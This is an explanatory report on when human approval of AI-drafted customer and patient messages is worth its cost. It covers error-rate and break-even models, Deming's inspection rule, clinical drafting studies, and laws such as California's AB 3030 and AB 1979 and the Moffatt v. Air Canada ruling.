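# Human review of AI output before it reaches customers: when it is justified and what evidence would justify relaxing it

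## What a review gate is and how it differs from other human oversight

Companies, hospitals and public bodies now use large language models, programs that generate text from patterns learned in large collections of writing, to answer the people who contact them. Some let the software send its answers directly. Others use a review gate, which means an employee must approve each answer before it is sent. The gate is meant to catch errors before they do harm, but it takes staff time on every message, including the many that have no errors.

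Review gates are already routine in patient messaging. WashU IT, the technology office of Washington University in St. Louis, describes a system used by the university's medical school and its partner BJC HealthCare, where clinicians receive more than 5 million patient messages a year. The software reads an incoming message, looks up the relevant parts of the medical record and drafts a reply. It never sends anything to a patient itself, and a member of the care team reviews, edits or discards the draft.

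### One message through the gate

A hypothetical online retailer of household appliances answers 10,000 customer messages a day. A language model writes the first draft of each answer, which is about 150 words long.

A customer asks this invented company for a refund on a gas heater she bought 40 days ago. The company's software gives the model her message, her order record and the returns page of the staff handbook, and within seconds the model drafts a reply offering a full refund. The draft goes into a queue, where a reviewer sees it side by side with the customer's message and the returns page. The page allows refunds for 30 days and free repairs for two years.

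The reviewer can approve the draft, edit it and approve the new version, or reject it. If she rejects it, she either writes her own answer or hands the case to a colleague. Here she replaces the refund with a free repair and approves the reply, which then goes to the customer. The approval log records the original draft, the version the customer received, the reviewer's name and the time she spent.

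Without the returns page on the screen, the reviewer could judge only whether the draft sounds right, and machine drafts usually do. *Joining forces for online feedback management* (Katsiuba, Dolata and Schwabe, 2025) describes this problem at a Swiss firm that writes replies to online reviews of hotels and restaurants. It quotes a professional writer who complains that an automatic reply is often a burden because it "looks good and correct, but it is not". Some drafts gave the wrong name for the restaurant.

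### What counts as a gate

A review gate is a step at which a person must approve an AI output before the customer receives it. If drafts go out automatically after ten minutes in the queue, or a busy team can switch the step off, it isn't a gate, even if someone usually checks the drafts. Aalto University's *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation*, a page from a course on building software with language models, makes a similar point about approval steps that are vague or easy to bypass. It also separates two jobs that a gate combines: "review checks quality, while approval preserves authority". A colleague who reads a draft and comments on it has reviewed it, but can't approve it unless their refusal would stop it from going out.

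The more familiar phrase "human in the loop" is too broad to identify a review gate. Salesforce's training unit *Use Human-in-the-Loop Practices in Your Business* applies it both to a marketer who checks a social media post before publication and to a support employee who reads chat logs to see whether the chatbot solved the customer's problem. Only the marketer's check is a review gate, because the support employee reads answers that customers have already received.

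The definition specifies when a person reviews the output, but not how well. Someone who clicks "approve" after two seconds still operates a gate, though perhaps a useless one, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias. Review is called meaningful when the reviewer has the time, knowledge, information and authority to change the outcome.

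Some arrangements sit at the edge of the definition.

A reviewer who can edit drafts but has no button to reject them can correct a wrong refund date. But she cannot stop a reply that should not be sent at all, such as a troubleshooting guide for a customer who has just reported a smell of gas, unless she can delete the whole text, write another and hold the message for as long as that takes. If she can do all of that, she can in effect reject the draft, and the step is a gate. If the message will go out in some form whatever she thinks of it, she is only copy editing and the step is not a gate.

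Templates are harder to classify. The Swiss firm in the study by Katsiuba and colleagues lets hotels and restaurants define standard replies to simple reviews, and these replies appear under the business's name. A person has approved the wording, but nobody has approved its use for a particular guest. If software picks the template, that choice is an AI output with no review gate, and the software could send an approved thank-you to a guest who reported food poisoning. One approval can reasonably cover thousands of identical notices to people in identical circumstances, but it covers much less when circumstances vary and software decides who gets which text.

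Customers using live chat expect answers in seconds and will not wait while each one is reviewed. Financial regulation in the United States has dealt with a version of this problem for years, under rules that apply to text of any origin. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, requires a qualified supervisor, called a principal, to approve each retail communication before the firm uses it, with some exceptions. Posts in interactive online forums are exempt, and firms may supervise them more flexibly, as they do correspondence, according to *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), FINRA's request for comment on a plan to modernise the approval rule. A chatbot's messages may or may not need prior approval, because their category depends on their nature and on how many people receive them, according to FINRA's *Frequently Asked Questions About Advertising Regulation*.

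A chatbot that sends answers before anyone has read them has no review gate, even if someone monitors the chat closely. A company can have both a gate and a live conversation if a person speaks to the customer and the AI drafts answers for that person. Caddy, an assistant that a UK government team developed with the charity Citizens Advice, works this way. *Building Caddy* (2025), from Scotland's national body for voluntary organisations, SCVO, explains that an adviser who is helping a client asks Caddy a question, Caddy drafts an answer from trusted sources such as GOV.UK, and a supervisor reviews the draft. *Introducing Caddy*, by the tool's developers, adds that the adviser sees the answer only if the supervisor approves it, and otherwise sees the supervisor's comments. This is a gate because the draft cannot reach the client without approval. It does not cover the conversation that follows,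 in which the adviser may shorten the approved answer or misremember it.

### Other kinds of oversight

Organisations use several other checks on AI output, often alongside a gate and sometimes instead of one. These checks differ mainly in which messages a person sees and when.

| Arrangement | Messages a person sees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Review gate | Every AI draft | Before the customer does |
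| Sampled review | A chosen share | Usually after sending |
| Escalation | Cases that a rule, a score or the customer singles out | Before the reply, for those cases only |
| Live monitoring | Conversations that look wrong or set off an alert | While they are under way |
| Automatic filter | None | Software checks before sending |
| Option to ask for a person | Cases in which the customer asks | After the customer asks |

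Sampled review measures quality. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the team behind GOV.UK Chat, a British government assistant that answers questions from official guidance, reviewed and scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-answer pairs during its pilots. Scores like these can show the team what to fix for later users, but they come too late for a person who has already acted on a wrong answer. GOV.UK Chat also leaves part of the checking to its users. *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), notes that every answer links to the source material so that people can verify it. This is sensible, but it relies on the person who knows least about the subject to spot mistakes.

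An automatic filter checks every message before it is sent. The Swiss firm's software scored each finished reply from 0 to 100 on 22 characteristics, including grammar, structure and whether the reply responded to the guest's complaints. It compared the result with a target of 85 to decide whether the writer could submit the reply. The writers mostly found the tool helpful, but they told Katsiuba and colleagues that it could mark Swiss German, or a client's habit of writing in lower case, as an error. A filter can detect only the problems its designers thought to measure. Companies can also use one to send low-scoring drafts to a person and the rest straight to customers. This is escalation, and it applies a review gate to only some drafts. Its protection depends on how accurate the score is, because no human sees a bad draft that scores high.

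Live monitoring and the option to ask for a person both depend on somebody noticing a problem. Customers value the option. In a survey of 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 by the research firm Gartner (2026), 87% said that companies using generative AI for service must provide access to a human agent. For some decisions, the law also gives people a right to human intervention. But the option does little about a plausible mistake. The customer with the gas heater, told that she will get a full refund, has no reason to ask for a person.

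### How common gates are

Good figures for customer messages alone are hard to find. The closest come from ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, which polled more than 3,400 people in those fields and published the results in March. Thirty-six percent said humans approve most AI-generated actions before execution, 26% said humans review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 11% said humans step in only when alerted to a possible problem. Another 20% did not know how their organisation oversees AI decisions. The question covered AI actions of every kind, so the 36% is at best a rough guide to how many companies have people approve replies to customers.

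Mixed arrangements seem to be the most common where AI systems act with some independence. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that 53% of organisations let such systems run alone on low-risk tasks and use human review for riskier ones, while 24% keep a human in the loop for most tasks. In customer service, Salesforce, which sells these systems, surveyed 3,075 service professionals in March and April for its *State of Service* (2026) and found that 40% of AI case-resolution work runs without any human. The other 60% does not necessarily involve a gate, since an employee may finish a case that began with several unreviewed AI replies. The same survey found that the share of service organisations using AI systems that act on their own had risen from 39% to 66% in a year, so ungated replies are probably more common at the end of 2026 than these spring figures suggest.

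### Defect rate, catch rate and escape rate

Three numbers describe what a gate does to errors. The defect rate, written p, is the share of AI drafts that contain an error that matters. The catch rate, d, is the share of those defective drafts that the reviewer stops or corrects. The escape rate is the share of all outputs that reach customers with an error. When a person reviews every draft,

escape rate = p × (1 − d)

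If 4% of drafts are defective and reviewers catch 75% of those, the escape rate is 0.04 × 0.25 = 1%. At the invented company, this means 400 defective drafts a day, of which reviewers catch 300 and customers receive 100.

With no gate, the escape rate is p, and all 400 defective drafts reach customers. Checking a sample after sending leaves the rate at 4% for that batch, though the findings may help the company improve later drafts. Suppose the invented company holds back a random fifth of its drafts for approval and sends the rest unread. Reviewers then see about 80 of the 400 defective drafts and catch 60, so 340 escape. Random checking before sending removes errors only in proportion to the share checked, which is why companies that gate only part of their output try to pick the riskiest part.

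The formula assumes that reviewers add no errors of their own, but a hurried edit can make a correct draft wrong. It also needs a settled definition of "an error that matters", because reviewers change drafts for many reasons. At the Swiss firm, Katsiuba and colleagues found that managers altered 61% of 2,560 AI-written replies before publication, compared with 15% of 15,098 replies by professional writers. The 61% can't be treated as a defect rate, because the changes to AI drafts averaged about 63 characters, which is enough to correct a wrong name but also enough to make a greeting warmer.

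### Kinds of error

Severe errors, which can cause serious harm or loss that is hard to undo, need a separate count because they are usually rare and an average over all errors will hide them. For example, an escape rate of 1% could mean a hundred clumsy delivery estimates a day, or ninety-nine clumsy estimates and one customer hurt by a gas leak.

It also matters whether the error is visible in the text. If a draft cites a refund policy the company does not have, a reviewer can find the false sentence by checking it against the returns page. But a draft that explains how to relight a gas heater and omits the instruction to air the room first may contain no false sentence. To catch the omission, the reviewer has to know that the instruction belongs there, because the text may give no sign that it is missing. A reviewer could have a high catch rate for invented policies and a low one for missing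 warnings, and a single value of d would hide the difference.

A wrong restaurant name is usually an isolated error, and the next draft may well get it right. Other errors have a common source, such as an out-of-date handbook page, and appear in every reply that draws on it. Suppose the invented company's 400 defective drafts on some day all repeat one false deadline. Reviewers who check them against the same outdated page will approve every one. If one reviewer knows the new deadline and tells the others, they can stop nearly all of them. If reviewers recognise three in four such shared mistakes, the catch rate over many days still averages 75% and escapes still average 100 a day, but on any particular day the number of escapes is close to zero or close to 400.

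## When checking every message is worth the cost

A review gate is justified economically when the expected loss from errors without it is greater than the cost of reviewing plus the expected loss from errors that remain. Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a company sends AI drafts to customers without review. If a fraction p of drafts contain an error, and each error that reaches a customer costs L on average, the expected loss per message is p × L. Human review that catches a fraction d of those errors reduces the expected loss to p × (1 − d) × L, a saving of p × d × L per message.

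Against this, the company pays c for each review, which covers the time to read the draft and sometimes to fix it. Customers also wait longer, and reviewers occasionally spoil a draft that was correct. The gate is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c + cost of delay + cost of errors that reviewers introduce

The algebra is simple, and most disputes are about the inputs. The defect rate has to come from the company's own messages, and the catch rate from its own reviewers working at their normal pace. Measured catch rates vary widely, so any single value of d in an example is an assumption. L has to include the customer's losses as well as the company's. A reply that wrongly refuses a refund saves the company money, so if only the company's losses counted, leaving such errors in would appear worthwhile.

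The argument also depends on averages being the right thing to compare. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing $20,000 costs $2 on average. A large retailer can sensibly treat that risk as a $2 expense, but a small firm can't if one such loss would bankrupt it.

### The break-even defect rate

If delay costs nothing and reviewers never spoil a good draft, the gate breaks even when p × d × L = c. Dividing both sides by d × L gives

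break-even defect rate = c / (d × L)

Above this rate the gate saves more than it costs. Below it, the company would lose less by sending the drafts unread.

A reviewer who costs her employer $30 an hour and spends two minutes on each draft costs $1 per review. Say she catches 60% of defective drafts. If an error that reaches a customer costs $50, perhaps because the company honours a discount that the model made up, review breaks even when 1 / (0.6 × 50), or about 3.3%, of drafts are defective. If the error costs $20,000, perhaps because a customer burns his hand following bad instructions for a gas heater, review breaks even at a defect rate of 1 / (0.6 × 20,000), or about 0.008% (one draft in 12,000).

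Reviewing all 10,000 of the hypothetical appliance retailer's daily drafts would cost $10,000 a day. To break even, reviewers would have to stop 200 of the $50 errors every day, or one $20,000 error every two days.

A better model can justify ending review when errors are cheap. If the defect rate falls from 4% to 1%, the company should stop reviewing drafts whose errors cost $50. But where errors cost $20,000, a 1% defect rate is still 120 times the break-even rate, so review should continue. The company should therefore work out what harm the other 1% of replies could cause before it bases a decision on an average accuracy of 99%.

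Most companies receive a mixture of high-stakes and routine messages. Suppose 200 of the invented company's daily messages concern gas safety, where an error costs $20,000, and the other 9,800 are routine, where an error costs $50, with a defect rate of 1% for both. Reviewing a draft costs $1 and saves, on average, $120 for a gas message and 30 cents for a routine one. Reviewing only the gas messages would leave the company $23,800 a day better off than reviewing nothing. Reviewing everything would leave it only $16,940 better off, because checking the routine replies loses $6,860 a day. A manager who looked only at the total for reviewing everything would see a gain and keep checking every message.

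Reviewing only the gas messages depends on the sorting software finding them, which can be hard because a customer may well mention an odd smell halfway through a complaint about a refund. If the software finds fewer than about 71% of the gas messages, the company is better off reviewing every message.

Delay and spoiled drafts raise the break-even rate, but not evenly. With c = $1 and d = 0.6, adding one of these costs at a time gives:

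| Loss from one escaped error | Review cost only | With delay at 50 cents a message | With 1 good draft in 1,000 spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 3.3% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| $20,000 | 0.008% | 0.013% | 0.17% |

The last column assumes that a spoiled draft does as much damage as a model error. Spoiled drafts then barely change the break-even rate when errors are cheap, but raise it about twentyfold when an error costs $20,000. High stakes cannot justify a gate whose reviewers add dangerous errors as often as they remove them, because a larger L increases the harm from the added errors as much as the benefit from the removed ones. A company with severe risks might let reviewers reject a safety message or pass it to a specialist, but not rewrite it on their own.

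### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories face the same choice when they inspect parts from suppliers. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for this in his book *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule using two costs, k1 for inspecting one part and k2 for repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. To minimise its average cost, the factory should inspect no parts if the share of bad ones is below k1/k2, and all of them if it is above. This is the break-even formula with d = 1, since the rule assumes that inspection catches every bad part.

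Deming describes a television maker that tested every integrated circuit at 30 cents each. Repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing would break even if 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, so testing wasted almost 30 cents a circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500. Mistakes occurred in one transaction in 1,000, twice the break-even rate, so it was cheaper to check every transaction.

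The rule is to review either every draft or none, because each additional review changes the expected cost by the same amount. If reviewing one draft saves money, reviewing all of them saves the most. This holds whether reviewers catch 60% of errors or all of them, provided that p, d and L are the same for every draft and don't depend on how many drafts the company reviews.

Written replies rarely meet those conditions. Messages differ in how serious an error would be, as the gas example shows, so the rule can apply at most within a group of similar messages. Reviewers may also disagree about whether a reply is defective, whereas the product's final test shows whether Deming's part is defective.

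The factory's final test finds every bad part before the product leaves, so k2 is a repair bill that an accountant can look up. After a reply goes out, only the customer tests it, and they may act on it without ever learning that it was wrong. This makes L much harder to estimate than k2. A company that stops reviewing also loses its main source of information about p.

The rule also needs a stable process. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, Deming (1975) described stability as something a factory achieves by removing unusual causes of variation one at a time. Papadakis, a quality-systems specialist who analysed several manufacturing cases in 1985, called continuous monitoring a critical assumption of Deming's rule. No parts made while the process was out of control should reach the inspector. In several of his cases, the manufacturer never improved the process enough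 to stop inspecting every part, and full inspection "remains necessary indefinitely".

AI drafting can change overnight when a supplier updates the model or a colleague edits the handbook, so the invented company could be safely below its break-even rate one day and far above it the next. Even in a factory, as SPC for Excel points out, "no inspection" means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is still stable. For AI drafts, that means reviewing a sample large enough to detect such a change.

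### What review costs in practice

A price of $1 assumes that reading a draft is quick. In medicine, where researchers have studied the work most closely, it often isn't.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analysed audit logs showing how 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used its patient-record software from October 2023 to August 2024. The software drafted a reply to every incoming message, and staff could start from the draft or write their own. They used 19.4% of the drafts. Improving the model's standing instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that staff did not answer, which gave them more text to look through.

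NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports on a study of more than 55,000 messages, in which the median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without one. Staff used a fifth of the drafts, so the 24-second saving works out to less than five seconds for each draft shown. If staff spent more than about six seconds on each draft they rejected, and the 355 seconds do not already include that time, the drafts took more time than they saved. Staff also chose when to use a draft and may have picked the easier messages, in which case the drafts saved even less.

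The 331 seconds matter more than the 24 when deciding whether to require review. A hospital that sent drafts unread would spend no staff time on them, so nearly all of that time goes to having a person approve the reply. At $30 an hour, 331 seconds cost $2.76, and the break-even rate for $50 errors rises from 3.3% to 9.2%. If a clinician's time costs $120 an hour, each reply costs about $11, and the break-even rate for $20,000 errors is roughly one in 1,100.

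Other studies also found that drafts saved little or no time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collected 23 studies. In a randomised study of 10,679 replies, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. In another study, of 162 clinicians, times did not change but scores for workload and exhaustion fell significantly. If drafts make the work less tiring, they are useful even when they save no time.

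In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026) estimated editing instead of time. They used 146,000 conversations from the patient portal of a rural hospital system, each consisting of a message from one of 10,105 patients and a clinician's reply. They set aside 144,000 conversations for training and tested models on two sets of 300 messages and one of 100. A separate language model compared each draft with a clinician's own reply and estimated how much the clinician would have to add and delete. It agreed with human annotators 96% of the time.

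Drafts from the two best systems would have reduced editing by 25% to 26%. These systems were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, and a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on clinicians' preferences. Without such training or extra instructions, small models asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies.

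Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman, taking a drug for acid reflux, who wrote that she had persistent nausea. The AI draft suggested changing her diet, but her physician asked whether she could be pregnant. To find that question, a reviewer has to think through the case from the beginning instead of polishing the draft, and that thinking is most of the work of writing the reply herself.

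Nobody in the Dartmouth study timed clinicians or sent the drafts to patients. A 26% cut in editing would probably reduce review time by less than 26%, because reviewers also have to read the sentences they keep.

### Slow answers and missing answers

Checking every message before it is sent delays every customer, including the great majority whose drafts were fine. If each check takes two minutes, the invented company needs about 333 hours of review a day, or 48 people working seven hours each. If fewer reviewers are on shift, a reply that the model wrote in seconds may not reach the customer until the next day.

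*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 366 studies and found that patients complained about delayed replies and clinicians about the workload. Some of the studies linked higher message volume to less capacity for new patients. Time that clinicians spend approving drafts could have the same effect, which a calculation based only on their wages would leave out.

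Delay can also be dangerous when errors are. A customer who smells gas could be harmed by a wrong answer or by a two-hour wait for a correct one. The company can immediately send her a short safety warning that a person approved in advance, while the full reply waits for review. It can also shorten the queue and still review every message. In one deployment that Guo and colleagues describe, software that routed patients' messages to the right staff reduced response times.

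When reviewers are scarce, some people may get no answer at all. Suppose the invented company can review only 8,000 drafts a day and leaves 2,000 customers without a reply. With a defect rate of 4% and a catch rate of 60%, it sends 128 wrong replies, compared with 400 if it sent all 10,000 drafts without review. At $50 an error, review avoids $13,600 in losses and costs $8,000, a net saving of $5,600, or $2.80 for each customer who gets no reply. If the harm from not replying is more than $2.80 per customer, the company should send all the drafts without review. If each error costs $20,000, the threshold rises to about $2,700, and leaving those customers without a reply will usually do less harm.

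In the New York study, 80% of messages received no reply. Staff did not necessarily neglect those patients, since a thank-you needs no answer and a phone call may have settled other questions. But if any of them did need a written answer, the draft did not help them because nobody approved it.

### Errors in human-written replies

People make mistakes too, so a fair test compares AI drafts with the replies that staff would otherwise write. The break-even formula applies to both. Suppose the invented company's employees make errors in 4% of routine replies, and the company has never thought it worthwhile to pay a second person to check them. It then has no economic reason to check AI drafts with a 2% defect rate, as long as the errors are equally costly and equally easy to catch. That condition may not hold, because a model with an outdated handbook page can misinform everyone who asks, while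 an employee who misremembers a deadline misinforms only the customers she serves.

As a human baseline for the Dartmouth results, Seegmiller and colleagues had three experts answer the same 40 messages and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. These human drafts would have reduced editing by only 24%, slightly less than the best AI drafts did. So most of the editing in that study reflects differences between competent clinicians. Patient Care Online reports that Tim Burdick, a family physician and one of the study's authors, does not expect portals to reply without clinician review. He may be right, but the study measured how closely drafts matched clinicians' replies, not harm to patients.

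Direct comparisons of quality give mixed results. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small et al., 2024) reports 175 ratings of AI drafts and 169 of replies by health professionals, all given by 16 primary care physicians. The physicians rated both favourably, but when several of them rated the same reply, they barely agreed. Their agreement was 0.11 for the quality of the information and 0.012 for whether the draft was usable, where 1 means perfect agreement. With so little agreement, an average rating is weak evidence of which replies contained errors.

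Among the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, retina specialists judged GPT-4's answers about as safe as experts' answers. Dermatologists found physicians' replies more accurate than those of GPT-3.5, an older model. In a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. At that rate, if reviewers catch 60% of errors and each review costs $11, checking every reply saves money when an error that reaches a customer costs more than about $260. But all these models are several generations old, so 7% is a poor estimate of p for a system in use at the end of 2026.

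### Losses that money measures badly

Deming, who proposed the all-or-none rule, doubted that companies could price all their losses. He wrote that "no dollar-value can be placed on the unhappiness of a customer", or on the future business that a defective item loses. He thought cost-benefit analysis was useful but seriously limited. He guessed that if Japanese manufacturers had relied on it in 1949 to decide whether to learn statistical quality control, they would have voted against learning it or still been studying the matter. The example shows how a calculation can go wrong when only the costs are easy to count, but it is one success chosen with hindsight and does not show that every expensive quality scheme is worthwhile.

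Customer messages have the same problem. The invented company knows exactly what it pays its reviewers, but not how many customers bought their next heater elsewhere after a careless reply, or how many accepted a wrong refusal because they trusted it. Records of complaints and refunds will miss most of these people. Some losses have no market price, such as a patient's weekend of fear after a reply made a harmless test result sound like cancer.

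A company can rearrange the formula to avoid putting an exact price on such harm. Checking every message is worth the cost when the average escaped error costs more than c / (p × d). If a review costs $1, reviewers catch 60% of defective drafts and one draft in 1,000 is defective, the threshold is about $1,670. Managers then have to judge only whether a typical escaped error is worse than losing that much. A serious burn clearly is, unlike a misspelled name, but people will disagree about the frightened weekend. More data on the model's accuracy would change the threshold but wouldn't settle that disagreement.

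## Reasons for review that a low error rate does not remove

Suppose the invented appliance retailer finds that its model makes fewer mistakes than its best employee, and that its reviewers have corrected nothing important for a year. It would have fewer reasons to check every reply, but the reasons that don't depend on how many drafts are wrong would remain.

Good accuracy data would remove any reason for review that amounts to preventing errors. If the drafts no longer contain invented refund policies, nobody needs to check for them. The same is true of dangerous advice about gas heaters, although severe errors are rare, so it takes far more data to show that they have almost stopped. Some objections that sound like matters of principle are also about errors. People often defend review by saying that a machine doesn't really understand the customer. Usually they expect it to miss something,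 as the draft to the woman with nausea missed a possible pregnancy. Drafts that reliably included a question about pregnancy would meet that objection, whether or not the model understood the customer.

Three other reasons for human review apply however accurate the AI is. The law may require a person's judgement, someone may have to take responsibility for what the reply states, or the company may owe the customer a person's attention.

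### When the law requires a person's judgement

The law may reserve a decision for certain people and make no exception for accurate software. If a message makes such a decision, one of those people must make the decision before the message goes out, even if the software would have reached the same one.

Medicine is the clearest case. In California, only a natural person with a licence may practise medicine, so AI may not diagnose or treat patients, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). Physicians may use AI as a tool, and they need not see the patient in person if their care meets the usual professional standard. A physician can therefore read a patient's record and approve a change of dose drafted by software, but the software may not send that change to the patient without a physician's approval.

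California's governor signed a law on 30 September 2026 that bars clinics and hospitals from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that legally requires a licence, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). It should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws signed this year. The law exempts communication that involves no professional judgement, such as reminders and notices that a health record has changed. A clinic can therefore let software tell a patient when her appointment is, but cannot let it advise her on its own whether to stop taking her blood pressure tablets.

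The argument's second premise is false for most companies. No licensing law reserves decisions about refunds or delivery dates for licensed professionals, so the argument gives the invented retailer no reason to review them.

Illinois has a stricter rule for therapy. Since August 2025, its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act has barred licensed therapists from letting AI generate treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations unless the therapist reviews and approves them. The Act also bars therapists from letting AI conduct therapeutic conversations directly with clients, however good its answers are.

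American brokerage firms have long worked under FINRA's Rule 2210, which FINRA now plans to modernise. Under the rule, whether a message needs a principal's approval depends mainly on how many people receive it. A message that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication and generally needs approval before use. A message to 25 or fewer is correspondence, which the firm may supervise according to risk, for example by checking a sample.

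FINRA's approach of counting readers makes sense when people write the letters, because a mistake in a brochure misleads more people than a mistake in a letter to one client. AI drafting weakens that distinction, because one outdated handbook page can put the same false deadline into 500 differently worded letters, misleading as many clients as a brochure would even though each letter looks like correspondence. A company that borrows FINRA's approach would do better to count how many replies rely on the same source or instruction, and have a person approve it before the model uses it.

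A clinic with excellent data still has to obey the licensing statute until legislators or regulators change it or grant a waiver. The best objection to this legal argument is that licensing laws exist to protect people from incompetence, so if software becomes more competent than the licence holders, the purpose of the law would favour letting it act alone. This is a serious case for changing the law, and Utah has already waived parts of its licensing law for some AI prescription services.

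The objection also leaves out a medical board's power to investigate a physician and take away her licence. That power gives her a reason to be careful and gives patients somewhere to complain, and better software does not replace either.

A legal requirement for human judgement does not ensure that anyone exercises it. Assemblymember Mia Bonta, who wrote AB 1979, makes this point in a statement that the Medical Board of California reproduces, citing a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they used a systematically biased model. Her law requires clinics to take reasonable steps so that a provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment", but a physician who approves every draft unread may still have that ability.

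### Laws that drop a warning when someone has reviewed the text

Other laws let the organisation choose between reviewing AI text and labelling it. California's AB 3030 does this for messages about a patient's health. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) requires a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information to include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and instructions for contacting a person. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and throughout an online chat. Neither the disclaimer nor the instructions are required if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The law does not cover messages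 about billing or appointments.

AB 3030 requires the disclaimer only when nobody has reviewed a message, whether or not it contains a mistake. A clinic can therefore drop review and print the disclaimer, which costs almost nothing, compared with roughly $11 for a clinician's time on each reply at the wage assumed earlier. From January, AB 1979 will limit that choice. A clinic could probably still send an unreviewed message that reports a test result from the record, with a disclaimer, but a disclaimer would not make the message lawful if it also advised the patient to change her medication.

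AB 3030 does not define "read and reviewed". It sets no minimum review time and does not state that review must come before sending, although Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) interprets it that way. That is surely the sensible interpretation, since a patient may act on a message as soon as she receives it. The law is more exact about who must review, so a licensed nurse qualifies but a receptionist does not.

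California's exemption of reviewed messages from the AI warning makes sense if a reviewed message is about as trustworthy as one the provider wrote herself. That is plausible when she has compared it with the patient's record. If she clicked "approve" after two seconds, the patient has lost the warning without getting a real check. California could have required a label on reviewed messages too. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024), written about a draft of the bill, describes a label stating that AI generated the message and a human reviewed it, though it also lists the exemption. The final law includes the exemption but not that label, so patients who receive a reviewed message may never learn that AI drafted it.

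The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption with an extra condition. Article 50(4), which the Act set to apply from 2 August 2026, requires organisations to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

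This covers very little customer service, because a private reply about a refund is not published to inform the public. But if the invented retailer used AI to write a public warning about a dangerous heater, it would probably have to label the warning or have someone review it and take editorial responsibility.

### Who stands behind the statement

The second argument for review concerns statements that commit the speaker to something, such as a promise of a refund. The promise is useful because the customer can hold somebody to it. A language model cannot be held to a promise because it has no money to pay with and no reputation or licence to lose. A person must therefore take responsibility for the statement, and they cannot do that without reading it.

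The last step of the argument is weak because companies are routinely responsible for text that no employee has read. A shop must answer for a price label printed by a machine, and a bank for a statement no employee has seen. The commitment comes from the company's decision to use the system, so the argument shows that someone must be answerable for the messages, but not that someone must approve each one.

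*Moffatt v. Air Canada* shows that a company can be held responsible for a chatbot's answer that none of its employees had approved. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the airline's chatbot to ask about bereavement fares. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website stated that passengers could not claim it afterwards, and Air Canada refused to pay.

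Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted in PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). In February 2024 he found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) reports that Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars of the 880.36 he had claimed. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and did not expect a customer to know which part of the site was right.

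A small-claims ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but the reasoning is persuasive, because a company that could disown its chatbot's mistakes would save money through automation while its customers bore the losses.

Statements about what a particular person did or thinks need human review, because a more accurate model can't make them true. Suppose a retailer's reply begins "I've looked into your complaint carefully" and ends with the name of an employee, Anna. If Anna has never seen the complaint, that sentence is false even if the refund decision is correct. The same applies to a reference that describes a manager's opinion of a former employee, or a letter in which a doctor writes that she has examined a scan.

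The retailer can solve the problem without human review by deleting the sentence and signing the reply with the company's name. A doctor can't do the same, because the patient wants to know what the doctor thinks. Whether Anna should be held responsible for drafts she approves in large numbers is a separate question from whether the company must be.

### Whether a gate lowers liability

The company is responsible for a statement whether or not a person reviewed it, so review can reduce its liability only by stopping errors that would have led to claims or by helping the company defend itself against the claims that remain.

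Under *Moffatt*, a company that reviews every reply could argue in its defence that it took reasonable care. The tribunal said negligent misrepresentation occurs "when a seller does not exercise reasonable care" to ensure that its statements are accurate and not misleading. Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable steps to do so.

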